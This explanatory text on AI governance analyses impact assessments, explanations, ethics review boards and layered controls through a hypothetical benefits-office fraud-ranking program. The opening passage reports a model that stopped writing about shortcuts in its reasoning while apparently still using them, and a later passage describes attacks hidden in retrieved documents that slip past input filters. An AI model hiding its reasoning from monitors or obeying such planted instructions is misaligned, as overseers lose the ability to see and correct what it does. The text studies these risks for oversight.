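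In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely reason it stopped mentioning them in the penalised run. However, this was only one small run. Google considered the danger serious enough that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

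The benefits office could make the same mistake. If it penalised its model for writing that a claimant did seasonal work, the model might stop mentioning seasonal work but keep using it. Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) includes a September 2026 TechCrunch report on plans for OpenAI's Astra model to use "recurrent depth", a technique that works outside the usual sequence of steps.

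The office can test a written reason by changing the fact it mentions. If the model's paragraph gives the shared account as the reason, staff could give the woman a separate account in a copy of her file and rerun the model. If the model still flags her, the shared account wasn't decisive, and the office shouldn't tell her in the letter that it was.

### When the explanation is true

Suppose the woman's letter passes every such test. The shared account and her changing income did put her on the list, and the letter sets out exactly how to respond. She sends the bank statement, and the office restores her payment four weeks later, but by then she has borrowed money for the rent. The explanation shows why the program ranked her claim highly, but it can't show that the office was justified in stopping her money because of a ranking, or in ranking claimants by suspicion at all.

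## Ethics review: who can say no

An audit can show that 1,500 of the 2,500 claims the program flags come from honest people, but not whether catching 1,000 frauds is worth making 1,500 honest households wait for their money. In an ethics review, people outside the project team make that judgment, and they can refuse the program or attach conditions even if it has passed every test.

Universities and hospitals have long had committees that seem to do this job. In the US, an institutional review board approves research on people before it starts. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) traces these boards to a 1979 report that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. But under federal rules, the boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying research findings. If a university team tried out the benefits program on volunteers, the board would ask whether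 the volunteers had consented, but not whether the finished program might leave claimants unable to pay their rent. Many AI projects never reach such a board, because they study data or an algorithm rather than human subjects.

Organisations have therefore set up other kinds of review. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices a company must make: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, resources, and decision-making, including whether its decisions are binding. Three existing designs differ on most of these.

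| | Company or hospital board | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Canada's peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly the organisation's own managers and specialists | Professors from many departments | One or more experts, preferably from outside the department |
| Timing | Anywhere from planning to use | After the funder chooses a project, before it releases the money | Shortly before launch |
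| Documents | From a written summary to every model | The grant proposal and a statement of risks | The impact assessment, supporting files and, where possible, the model |
| Authority | Some boards can stop a project, others only advise | The panel recommends and the funder decides | The expert recommends and the department decides |
| Independence | Members usually work for the organisation | Panel and researchers share an employer | The department chooses the expert and may pay |

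### Boards inside companies and hospitals

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports on interviews conducted between July and September 2023 with 17 people who build, study or regulate AI. Eight of them described a board that reviewed algorithms at their organisation. Four of the boards were in health care, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

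Five of the eight boards could stop a project. Both finance boards decided by consensus. One health board decided by majority vote, another had to be unanimous, and a third left the decision to its co-chairs. The technology board, the government board and a fourth health board could only advise. That health board was made up of clinicians and reviewed algorithms when developers asked it to.

The voting rule matters most to a member with an unpopular concern. If the benefits office had a panel of five and only the welfare adviser objected to stopping people's payments, she would lose four to one under majority voting but could block the program if the panel had to be unanimous. A unanimity rule would give her colleagues a reason to negotiate with her, but also a reason to choose a more agreeable adviser for the next panel.

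A board also needs a way to find out which systems exist. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. An oversight committee and three specialised subcommittees follow each one from development into daily use. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports that they were monitoring 52 algorithms at the time. One of the four phases in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* is a "silent evaluation", in which the hospital runs a model on current cases before it influences anyone's care. The benefits office could do the same by letting the program rank claims for three months without showing investigators the list.

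These boards are usually made up of people who know the organisation well. At UCI Health in California, data scientists and IT staff vet a proposal before it goes to a committee of medical, nursing, legal, compliance and operational leaders. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*, the committee's head says that everyone responsible for using, maintaining or governing a tool is included. That doesn't cover patients, and an equivalent committee at the benefits office would include the head of investigations and the office's lawyer but no claimants.

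### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University tied its ethics review to grant funding. Since 2020, researchers applying for grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) have had to write a statement about the harm their project could do to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Early applicants often named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers now also ask applicants what they will do about the dangers they name.

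HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors then read each one, and one of them comes from a different field. They comment in writing and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some of the researchers to respond, which can take several rounds. HAI doesn't release the money until the review is complete. But HAI makes the final decision, so it can fund a project against the panel's advice.

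In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small ones, and it eventually supported every project. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals, from over 250 researchers and worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Panellists had flagged a risk of bias in 80% of projects and of deliberate misuse in 61%.

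The panel often noticed issues that the researchers had missed. It raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small grants, including 18 that it passed without asking for a response. One large project planned to build AI tutors to keep students learning over the long term. The panel pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students might concentrate on those easiest to keep and neglect the poorer students who drop out most. It also worried that schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to design for a classroom with a teacher in it, test the tutors with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity.

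Other promises were weaker. A team developing a sensor to measure stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers could use it to monitor their staff. After two rounds of discussion, the panel accepted the researchers' promise to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published about the sensor, although employers could easily ignore those explanations.

Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. If it influenced none of the other 12 projects, the figure would be about 38%. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change they had made, although six more were at an early stage and expected some effect. One of the four had changed the main research question to put privacy first. Another researcher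 might have made changes but had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

These results come from the people who designed the review, although they brought in outside researchers to do the interviews. Some applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The record of 41 approvals is also hard to interpret, because the panel may have fixed every serious problem or may have been reluctant to refuse its colleagues. Panellists disagreed about how readily they should recommend rejection.

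One medical researcher complained that the process hadn't helped with the hardest part, deciding whether a project's benefits outweigh its ethical drawbacks. A panel can make researchers consider that question, but it may be no better than they are at answering it.

### Canada's outside experts

In Canada, a system's impact assessment determines how much peer review it needs. A federal department must consult at least one expert about a system at impact level II or III. At level IV it must consult at least two, who must produce at least two independent reports. The Government of Canada strongly recommends consulting several experts at every level, because the review covers both technical and ethical questions. Each expert should have at least five years' relevant experience, though a department can accept a mix of education and experience instead.

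Experts must disclose anything that could compromise their impartiality, such as past work on the system, ties to the department or payment for the review. The department assesses each conflict and can't hire the expert if it can't resolve the conflict. The guide advises departments to look outside their own staff and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's work. But the department still selects the expert and may pay the fee, so an expert who hopes for more of this work has a reason to be lenient.

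The expert's first job is to check the answers in the assessment against the evidence and confirm the impact level. If she finds mistakes that call for a new assessment, she should stop until the department has dealt with them. This check can matter more than anything she recommends later. The benefits office reached Level II with 62 mitigation points, the minimum for the 15% deduction. Suppose the expert asks to see the bias test behind one of those points and learns that nobody has run it. The office drops to 61 points, loses the deduction and returns to 53%, which is Level III. At that level, a human must make every final decision, and the head of the department must approve the program.

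Her recommendations carry less weight, because the department can reject any of them if it gives a reason. Her report and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program, who also approves Level II systems. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before launch, but the guide only encourages it to publish its response. A claimant might therefore read that an expert wanted payments to continue during checks and never learn why the office refused.

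Timing also limits what the expert can achieve. The guide suggests allowing one to three months, late enough in the project for her to examine a nearly finished system. She can inspect test results, source code and sometimes the model itself. Stanford's panel sees none of these because it reviews projects when the researchers have only a plan. But by the time the expert starts, the benefits office will have signed a contract and trained its investigators. The guide's checklist includes data quality, fairness, privacy, security and readiness for launch. Experts may raise other ethical points, but few departments at this stage will want to hear that they shouldn't rank claimants at all. An office that wanted advice on whether to rank them would have to consult the expert before buying the software, then bring her back to inspect the result.

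### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google set up an outside council to advise it on difficult questions such as facial recognition. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former US diplomat. They were to meet four times that year and provide "diverse perspectives". Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The announcement gave them no power to stop or delay a product.

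One appointee to Google's council soon declined to serve. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on immigration and on gay and transgender people. Google abolished the council nine days after announcing it.

None of the council's members worked for Google, so they were more independent of it than Stanford's panellists are of Stanford. But Google chose them, decided how often they would meet and could dismiss them all at once. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*, a dozen experts explained what they thought had gone wrong. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said that without real authority and public accountability, nobody can tell whether such a board is a moral compass or "just another rubber stamp". Sam Gregory of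 Witness, a human rights organisation, wanted a group that could say no to projects. Jake Metcalf of Data & Society said that companies are comfortable with daily work to reduce harm, such as running a bias-detection tool, but terrified of judging whether to abandon a product line because it harms marginalised people.

Google closed the council because of a dispute about its members, so the episode doesn't show how the company would have responded to unwelcome advice. It does show that a board has little protection when it depends entirely on the company it advises. Google's employees had more influence. According to Time, their protests a year earlier had forced the company to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract.

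### Whether reviews change projects

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern its AI. Their evidence is mostly interviewees' opinions. Besides the eight interviewees who had a board, seven others thought one would be promising at their organisation, and only one disagreed, because the organisation was too small. But few could compare a board with the alternatives from experience. Only the two from finance organisations with boards reported using impact assessments or outside audits, and only one interviewee's organisation was developing training.

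Nearly all of them also struggled to define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, but a board could score well on that measure by approving everything. Two people wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught, which would be more informative. One suggested judging success by brand reputation and the absence of lawsuits.

Later research on hospitals hasn't settled the matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues searched for publications up to March 2026 and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care. All 19 give an important role to multidisciplinary bodies. Yet only six of the frameworks came from primary studies, and 17 scored three or less out of seven for explaining how to put them into practice. Experts favour such bodies, but their agreement isn't evidence that the bodies prevent harm.

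Better evidence about what reviewers change comes from academic publishing. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, lets reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) compared 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn from ICLR with later versions of the same papers. In 217 cases, their authors had made no visible change to address the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 (17%) showed a change in methods or procedures, such as removing people's names from data or adding a safety test.

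Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper was rejected. In most cases only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, so authors could dismiss it as one person's opinion. The 17% may understate what flags achieve, because the study leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that authors abandoned. Still, the study compares what researchers wrote before and after review rather than relying on their own accounts.

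Stanford's panel may have got results without a veto because researchers needed the grant and couldn't have it until the panel had finished. Canada's expert has some of the same leverage, since a department can't launch a Level II system until it has published her review. Google didn't need anything from its council. The complaint that ethics boards make a company look respectable without restraining it therefore fits Google's council much better than Stanford's panel, which led at least a few researchers to rethink their projects. The complaint may also fit the three boards in the interview study that could only advise.

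A panel can also lose its leverage after the review. If it refused the fraud program, a manager at the benefits office could wait a year, rename the program and take it to a different committee. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and the office could apply the same rule to its projects. Panels also need to follow up on the conditions they set. Stanford planned to re-examine each project when researchers submitted their annual grant reports, so the panel could check whether they had kept their promises.

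Giving reviewers the power to stop a project can delay useful systems. One person in the interview study said full approval of a health algorithm could take more than a year. If the benefits office wanted software that found underpaid claimants and sent them the missing money, a year's delay would hurt the people the panel meant to protect. A quick check for low-risk systems would help, and one finance board already approves some of these almost instantly.

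For the fraud program, the office could put a former claimant on its panel and forbid managers to sign the contract until the panel approves it. The director could still overrule the panel, but she would have to publish her reasons and explain to claimants why the office needs to stop their payments before anyone has read their files.

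## The argument that several controls are safer than one

The benefits office now has four controls: an impact assessment, an audit, explanations and an ethics panel. None is reliable alone. The project team may not foresee a harm, the auditor may test the wrong measure, an explanation may mislead a claimant, and the panel may approve a program it should refuse. Using all four together seems safer, since one may catch what another misses.

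Engineers call the use of several layers of protection *defence in depth*. A nuclear power station, for example, needs reliable equipment, instruments that detect trouble, and emergency plans in case everything else fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains the idea with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

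Applied to an organisation, the argument has four premises:

1. Every control misses some failures.
2. Different controls miss different failures.
3. If any one control catches a failure, the organisation stops it.
4. Adding a control does not weaken the others.

Here, a failure means any fault in the program, or in how the office uses it, that would harm claimants. Few people would deny that every control misses some failures. The other premises are less certain, and if they are false, layered controls can be worth very little.

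### What three controls miss together

Suppose three controls each miss 30% of failures, and whether one misses a failure doesn't affect whether another does. Out of 1,000 failures, the first control would miss 300. The second would miss 90 of those, and the third would miss 27 of those 90, so the three together would miss 2.7% of failures (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 failures lie in a shared blind spot, so all three controls miss them. Each control still misses 300 in total, so it misses 100 of the other 800, or 12.5%. Only about two of those 800 get past all three controls (800 × 0.125³). With the 200 in the blind spot, about 202 failures get through, or 20%.

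| Number of controls | Missed if the controls are independent | Missed if 20% of failures lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

An office that tested each control separately could not tell which column applied to it, because each control misses 30% in both. With the blind spot, a third control lowers the combined miss rate by only about one percentage point, and no number of extra controls can bring it below 20%.

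One control improved to a 15% miss rate would catch more failures than all three combined. To reach that rate, it would have to catch at least 50 of the 200 failures in the blind spot, so its staff would need new information as well as more time. Halving the blind spot to 10% of failures would also help. If each control still missed 30% overall, the three together would miss about 11%.

Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten protections each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but once in ten times if they always failed together. Dung and Mai study techniques for keeping powerful AI systems safe, and they conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions from the rest. Interviews with 20 former claimants, for example, would measure the benefits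 program's error rates poorly, but they would reach people the audit misses.

### Why people who work separately miss the same failures

Controls can fail together even if nobody has copied anyone else's work, because some failures are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose half of all failures are easy to find and half are hard, and each control misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each control still misses 30% on average. But three controls together miss 0.1% of the easy failures and 12.5% of the hard ones, which averages 6.3%, more than twice the 2.7% in the first calculation.

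Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for AI models that write software and check it. The same mathematics applies to any two controls:

Share that both miss = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from one case to another. In the example of easy and hard failures, both controls miss the same 13% of failures, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent, so the covariance is four percentage points. Ghanem credits the formula's main lesson to the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

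An office can estimate how independent its controls are by planting, say, 100 known faults in a practice project and recording which ones each control catches. If the assessment and the audit each miss 30 faults, and they are independent, both should miss about nine of the same ones. If both miss the same 21, that is more than twice the number expected. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for AI models and notes that shared misses can also be fewer than independence predicts if designers deliberately choose different methods.

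### Where shared blind spots arise

Before counting its controls, the office needs to know which of them could detect a particular failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated chatbot and invented detection rates. Three layers of defence let through 6% of attacks that a user types directly. But when the attack is hidden in a document the chatbot retrieves, a filter on the user's message only lowers the success rate from 80% to 76%, because it doesn't check the document.

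The benefits office's controls have similar gaps:

| Failure | Controls that could catch it |
|---|---|
| The program wrongly flags seasonal workers more often | The assessment, if the team thinks of them; the audit, if it compares errors; explanations, if someone studies many together |
| A joint account makes an honest claimant look suspicious | Her explanation |
| People stop claiming after a check | The assessment, if the team talks to former claimants |
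| The office has no good reason to rank claimants by suspicion | The ethics review |

For most of these failures, the office has only one control rather than four. Where several controls could catch the same failure, they may still all miss it for the same reason.

The controls may all rely on the same project documents. Suppose the software company discarded old claims with incomplete earnings records and never wrote this down. The assessors can't discuss it, the ethics panel reads only the assessment, and an auditor who works from the project file has no reason to ask about it. The reasons in claimants' letters might still hint at the problem, but someone would have to read a few hundred letters to notice.

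The controls may also use the same list of harms, sometimes because the office wants to be efficient. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, encourages audit, risk and compliance staff to coordinate. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) says the benefits include less redundant work and a better chance of finding risks that nobody covers. It also suggests using AI to help create a common set of risk definitions, which would make it easier for a director to compare four reports. But if the common list includes sex, race, age and disability and omits seasonal work, the teams may all fail to test for it. The office could instead ask each team to write its own list before seeing anyone else's, then combine the lists.

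A shared manager can cause the same problem. If the head of investigations commissions the assessment, hires the auditor and appoints the panel, her wish to launch by April can influence all three. Without anyone lying, the team doing the assessment might round a risk down to "medium", the auditor might postpone a slow test, and the panel might accept a promise to fix something later.

Ghanem describes an engineering standard, IEEE 1012, that requires independent checkers to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still rely on the same language model. If the benefits team and its outside auditor both asked that model whom the program might harm, they could easily receive the same incomplete answer. Ghanem hypothesises more broadly that AI models with a common origin fail together when they build, defend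 and test software, but notes that researchers have not yet tested this across all three roles.

### When someone catches a failure and nobody stops it

Suppose the office has three independent controls that together catch 97.3% of failures, but all three report to one manager, who acts on 60% of what they find. About 42% of failures still reach claimants. A single control that misses 30% of failures but can block the program would do better, because it stops everything it catches.

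Sending the reports to different people would also help. Suppose three managers each receive one report, decide separately, and can each stop the program. If each report identifies 70% of failures and each manager acts on 60% of those, each control would catch 42% of failures (0.7 × 0.6), and about 20% would get past all three (0.58³). Sending all three reports to one manager who has already made up her mind would help much less.

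If managers at the benefits office need the ethics panel's approval to sign the contract, the panel can block it. The auditor usually arrives after they have signed, but the office could give audit findings the same force by agreeing a limit in advance. For example, if the program flagged honest seasonal workers at more than 1.2 times the rate for other honest claimants, the office would suspend it until the director published her reasons for restarting it.

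However, each added gate can also block good projects. If three gatekeepers each wrongly blocked 5% of good projects, independently of one another, about 14% would fail to get through.

### Whether people check less when others also check

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

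In a common-mode error, one fault defeats the whole system, as when a guard secretly works for the attackers. In social shirking, each guard relaxes because others are also watching. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. The benefits office would be overcompensating if it let the program stop payments automatically because an auditor and a panel had both approved the program. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three hypotheses.

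The effect of shirking depends on how much people relax. In Sagan's illustration, described by Bunn (2004) in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, one guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn changed only the size of the decline. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that, apart from this decline, the guards succeed or fail independently.

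| Guards | Each extra guard costs everyone 15 percentage points | Each extra guard makes everyone 15% less effective | Each extra guard makes everyone 5% less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's figures, adding a third guard already does slight harm, but if each guard loses only 5% of her effectiveness, more guards keep helping. Bunn points out that there was no public data on which pattern was realistic, and suggests measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. Similarly, an auditor may find it easier to criticise a director's favourite project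 if the ethics panel has already done so.

Shirking may be a problem in offices too. Some respondents to a survey for the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* warned of an "audit will catch it" attitude. Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that backup checkers can strengthen accountability or obscure it.

Shirking would have to be severe, however, before three controls did worse than one. If three independent controls each caught only 50% of failures, together they would miss 12.5%, less than half of the 30% missed by a single control that catches 70%. Each would have to fall to about 33% before the single control did better. If the controls also had the 20% blind spot, each would have to fall only to 40%. For the benefits office, shared documents and a shared list of harms are therefore probably a bigger problem than shirking.

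### Duplicated checks and dependent steps

Layering controls works when they duplicate a check, so that one can catch a failure that another misses. Some controls instead form a sequence in which a later step happens only if an earlier one works, and adding steps to such a sequence can make the result worse.

Suppose an office rates every proposed system and sends only those rated high-risk to an auditor and an ethics panel. Staff wrongly give a low rating to 30% of harmful systems, which get no further review. The auditor and the panel each independently miss 30% of the harmful systems they see, so 9% of the remaining 70%, or about 6% of all harmful systems, get past both. Altogether, 36% of harmful systems get through. The office would do better to skip the rating and send everything to the auditor, who would miss 30%. If it sent everything to both the auditor and the panel, only 9% would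 get through.

Canada's questionnaire partly has this weakness, since the lowest rating exempts a system from the expert review that might have corrected the rating. But an office can't have experts review every spell-checker, so it needs some way to choose which systems they review. It could require a review of any system that might delay a payment, whatever its rating. It could also send a random tenth of low-rated systems for full review. This would catch only about 3% of all harmful systems, but it would show the office how often its low ratings were wrong.

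Two controls that can each catch the same problem may both miss it if one relies on the other. Both the assessment and the audit can discover that the program treats seasonal workers badly, but an auditor who takes her list of groups from the assessment will miss any group it leaves out. She could avoid this by looking at what the wrongly flagged claims have in common. If a quarter of them came from people with seasonal earnings, who make up a fifth of claimants, she would have a reason to investigate.

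### The three-lines model

Many large organisations try to make their controls independent by dividing responsibilities into three lines. The IIA's *Three Lines Model* (2020) describes the usual division:

- **First line:** staff who provide the organisation's services and manage the risks involved.
- **Second line:** specialists, for instance in compliance or security, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions.
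- **Third line:** internal auditors, who report to the governing body, such as a board of directors.

At the benefits office, the project team that writes the assessment and the letters to claimants is in the first line. A data protection officer, or an ethics panel of staff, is in the second. The internal auditor who tests the program is in the third. All three lines work at the same time, so the numbers don't indicate an order. Outside auditors can give the board further assurance.

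The model removes some shared blind spots. Internal auditors answer to the board, so they don't depend on the manager who wants the program. They should have unrestricted access to people and data, so they can look beyond the project documents. They must also not give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. But the IIA considers second-line staff "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line, because their advice forms part of management's decisions.

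None of these protections prevents all three lines from using the same list of harms. A revised version of the model, published on 8 July 2026, puts more emphasis on coordination. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) says that collaboration and reliance among the lines improve risk coverage. That may well be true of risks already identified, but an auditor who relies on the second line's work can also miss the risks that the second line missed.

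The boundaries are often unclear as well. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks argues that the revised definition of the second line is too broad because information security staff, for example, both run controls and advise on them. In the survey for *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 32% of respondents said their head of internal audit had some second-line duties. At the benefits office, an audit head with such duties could help design the fraud program's safeguards and later have to judge them.

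Independence also limits internal auditors' authority. They stay independent partly by not making management decisions, so they can't control an approval step. The people best placed to judge the program honestly therefore have to persuade someone else to stop it.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggests how AI companies could adopt the model, but reports finding no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Schuett also collects criticisms of the model from banking, where regulators began recommending it after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. First-line staff often had more to gain from profits than from caution. Second-line staff could be too close to first-line staff, lack the expertise to challenge them, or fail to realise that they saw only what first-line staff chose to show them. If several people share responsibility for a risk, each may assume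 that another is dealing with it.

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) found "Potemkin villages" in banks, which made control look effective when it was not. Senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board. It also wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work.

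The benefits office could do the same by making one director responsible for payments that the program wrongly delays. If the auditor reported that honest seasonal workers were losing their money too often, the board would have to decide within, say, ten working days whether to suspend the program. The director couldn't use the panel's approval as an excuse.

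## What the evidence says about combining controls

An independent auditor, an ethics panel with a veto and a director who answers for the results all cost money. So far, the case for paying for all three rests on reasoning and invented figures for the share of problems each one catches. A comparison of real systems would be more convincing.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison, randomised or not, of the harm caused by AI systems given only an impact assessment and those also given an outside audit and an ethics review. Ideally, a researcher would assign planned systems to the two groups at random. One obstacle is the number of systems needed. If 20% of systems with one control and 10% of those with all three caused serious harm, the researcher would need about 200 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few organisations have 400 similar systems.

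Reviews of the research also point to a lack of testing. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) summarised nine earlier reviews of AI governance. Those reviews recommended committees, audits and risk management, but few explained how an organisation should carry them out. The paper calls for studies of whether the recommendations work in practice. One person chose the nine reviews, from only two digital libraries, so the search may have missed better evidence.

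In health care, designers of governance frameworks nearly always recommend several controls. Of the 19 frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed, 17 call for risk assessment and management, 18 for validation or evaluation, and 16 for maintenance and monitoring. But 14 scored three or less out of seven for the methods behind them. A hospital that copies one of these frameworks is therefore relying on a widely shared opinion about layered controls that may be right but has had little testing. In *Bridging the Gap*, a master's dissertation covering 38 studies, Lee (2026) concludes that the effectiveness of governance depends on context. That is plausible but doesn't help an office decide whether a fourth control is worth the money.

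### What 480 public failures can show

Researchers can also start with failures and look for the controls that should have prevented them. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They used software to search the reports for signs that organisations had followed the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

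The study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after launch in 77.1% of the 480 incidents. Organisations recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly after it had done harm. Only 0.4% of incidents, or about two, had public evidence of a data protection impact assessment.

The 0.4% reflects what gets published more than what organisations do. Most organisations keep these assessments private, and a journalist reporting on a faulty chatbot has little reason to ask for one. The GDPR also applied to only 219 of the incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the lack of evidence by putting 92.2% of those 219 in a separate category for it. The monitoring figure also needs caution, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and companies involved in earlier incidents had no such monitoring duty.

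Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 47 incidents (9.8%) failed to comply with two or more of the three sets of rules. They conclude that having several sets of rules doesn't automatically create a safety net, which may be true, but the figure can't show it. Evidence was so scarce that they classed only nine incidents as breaking the GDPR, so at most nine of the 47 can involve it. The figure also doesn't measure how many controls an organisation had. One good monitoring team could be enough to satisfy all three sets of rules, and an organisation with four separate controls could still break all three.

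Organisations detected 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, and in 21 of these (87.5%) they had at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement. They had done so in only 5.3% of the 456 incidents brought to light by outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators. This difference is weak evidence for internal monitoring because the researchers used the method of detection to help decide whether an organisation had met the requirement, which would create some of the gap by itself.

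The gap is much smaller for the NIST framework, which also covers matters such as communication and withdrawing a system. On that framework, 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of other incidents. Monitoring also counts towards this score, so part of this gap may come from how the score is calculated. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 incidents is a small number, and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

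They also point out that the database probably misses failures that organisations find and fix before outsiders hear of them. This makes it nearly useless for comparing combinations of controls. Suppose nine benefits offices have four controls each, a tenth has only one, and every office starts with 100 faults. Three faults get past the controls in each of the nine offices, and 30 get past the single control in the tenth. The database would contain 27 failures from the offices with four controls and 30 from the office with one. A reader might conclude that the extra controls make little difference, although each office with four controls let through only a tenth as many faults. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to know how many organisations use each combination and how many faults they catch privately.

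### What executives report

People who run AI governance can describe the failures that never reach a database. Beulen and Dans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms*, interviewed 23 chief data officers, the executives responsible for an organisation's data, between February and April 2025. They asked about five mechanisms that they had found in earlier research:

| Mechanism | Conclusion |
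|---|---|
| AI steering committee | Currently the most important |
| Involving the people with a stake in the system | A precondition |
| A named owner for each model and its data | A precondition |
| Audits and impact assessments | "Hygiene" |
| Staff training | "Hygiene" |

"Hygiene" here seems to mean something basic that every organisation should have. In September 2025, Beulen and Dans asked 31 European data chiefs at a workshop what they would need to govern AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. On a seven-point scale, greater involvement by the business scored highest, averaging 5.8. More audit effort and more frequent assessments scored lowest, at 4.4.

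This is not a good reason for the benefits office to cut its audit budget. The workshop question was about increasing audits, so a low score could come from someone who thinks audits are useless or someone who already has enough. Beulen and Dans asked interviewees whether organisations benefit from each mechanism and worked out the order from the answers, without asking anyone to rank them. All the interviewees came from the researchers' professional network. Like the interviewees who praised ethics review boards, they mostly gave opinions on arrangements that nobody had tested against an alternative.

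The executives' reasons are more useful than the ranking. Several said a model needs an owner with clearly defined responsibilities, and one complained that when a committee shares responsibility, there is "not one throat to choke". Britain's banking commission had reached a similar view after the financial crisis. If the executives are right, adding an audit won't help much until somebody has to act on its findings.

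The consultancy EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue of more than $1 billion. Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings.

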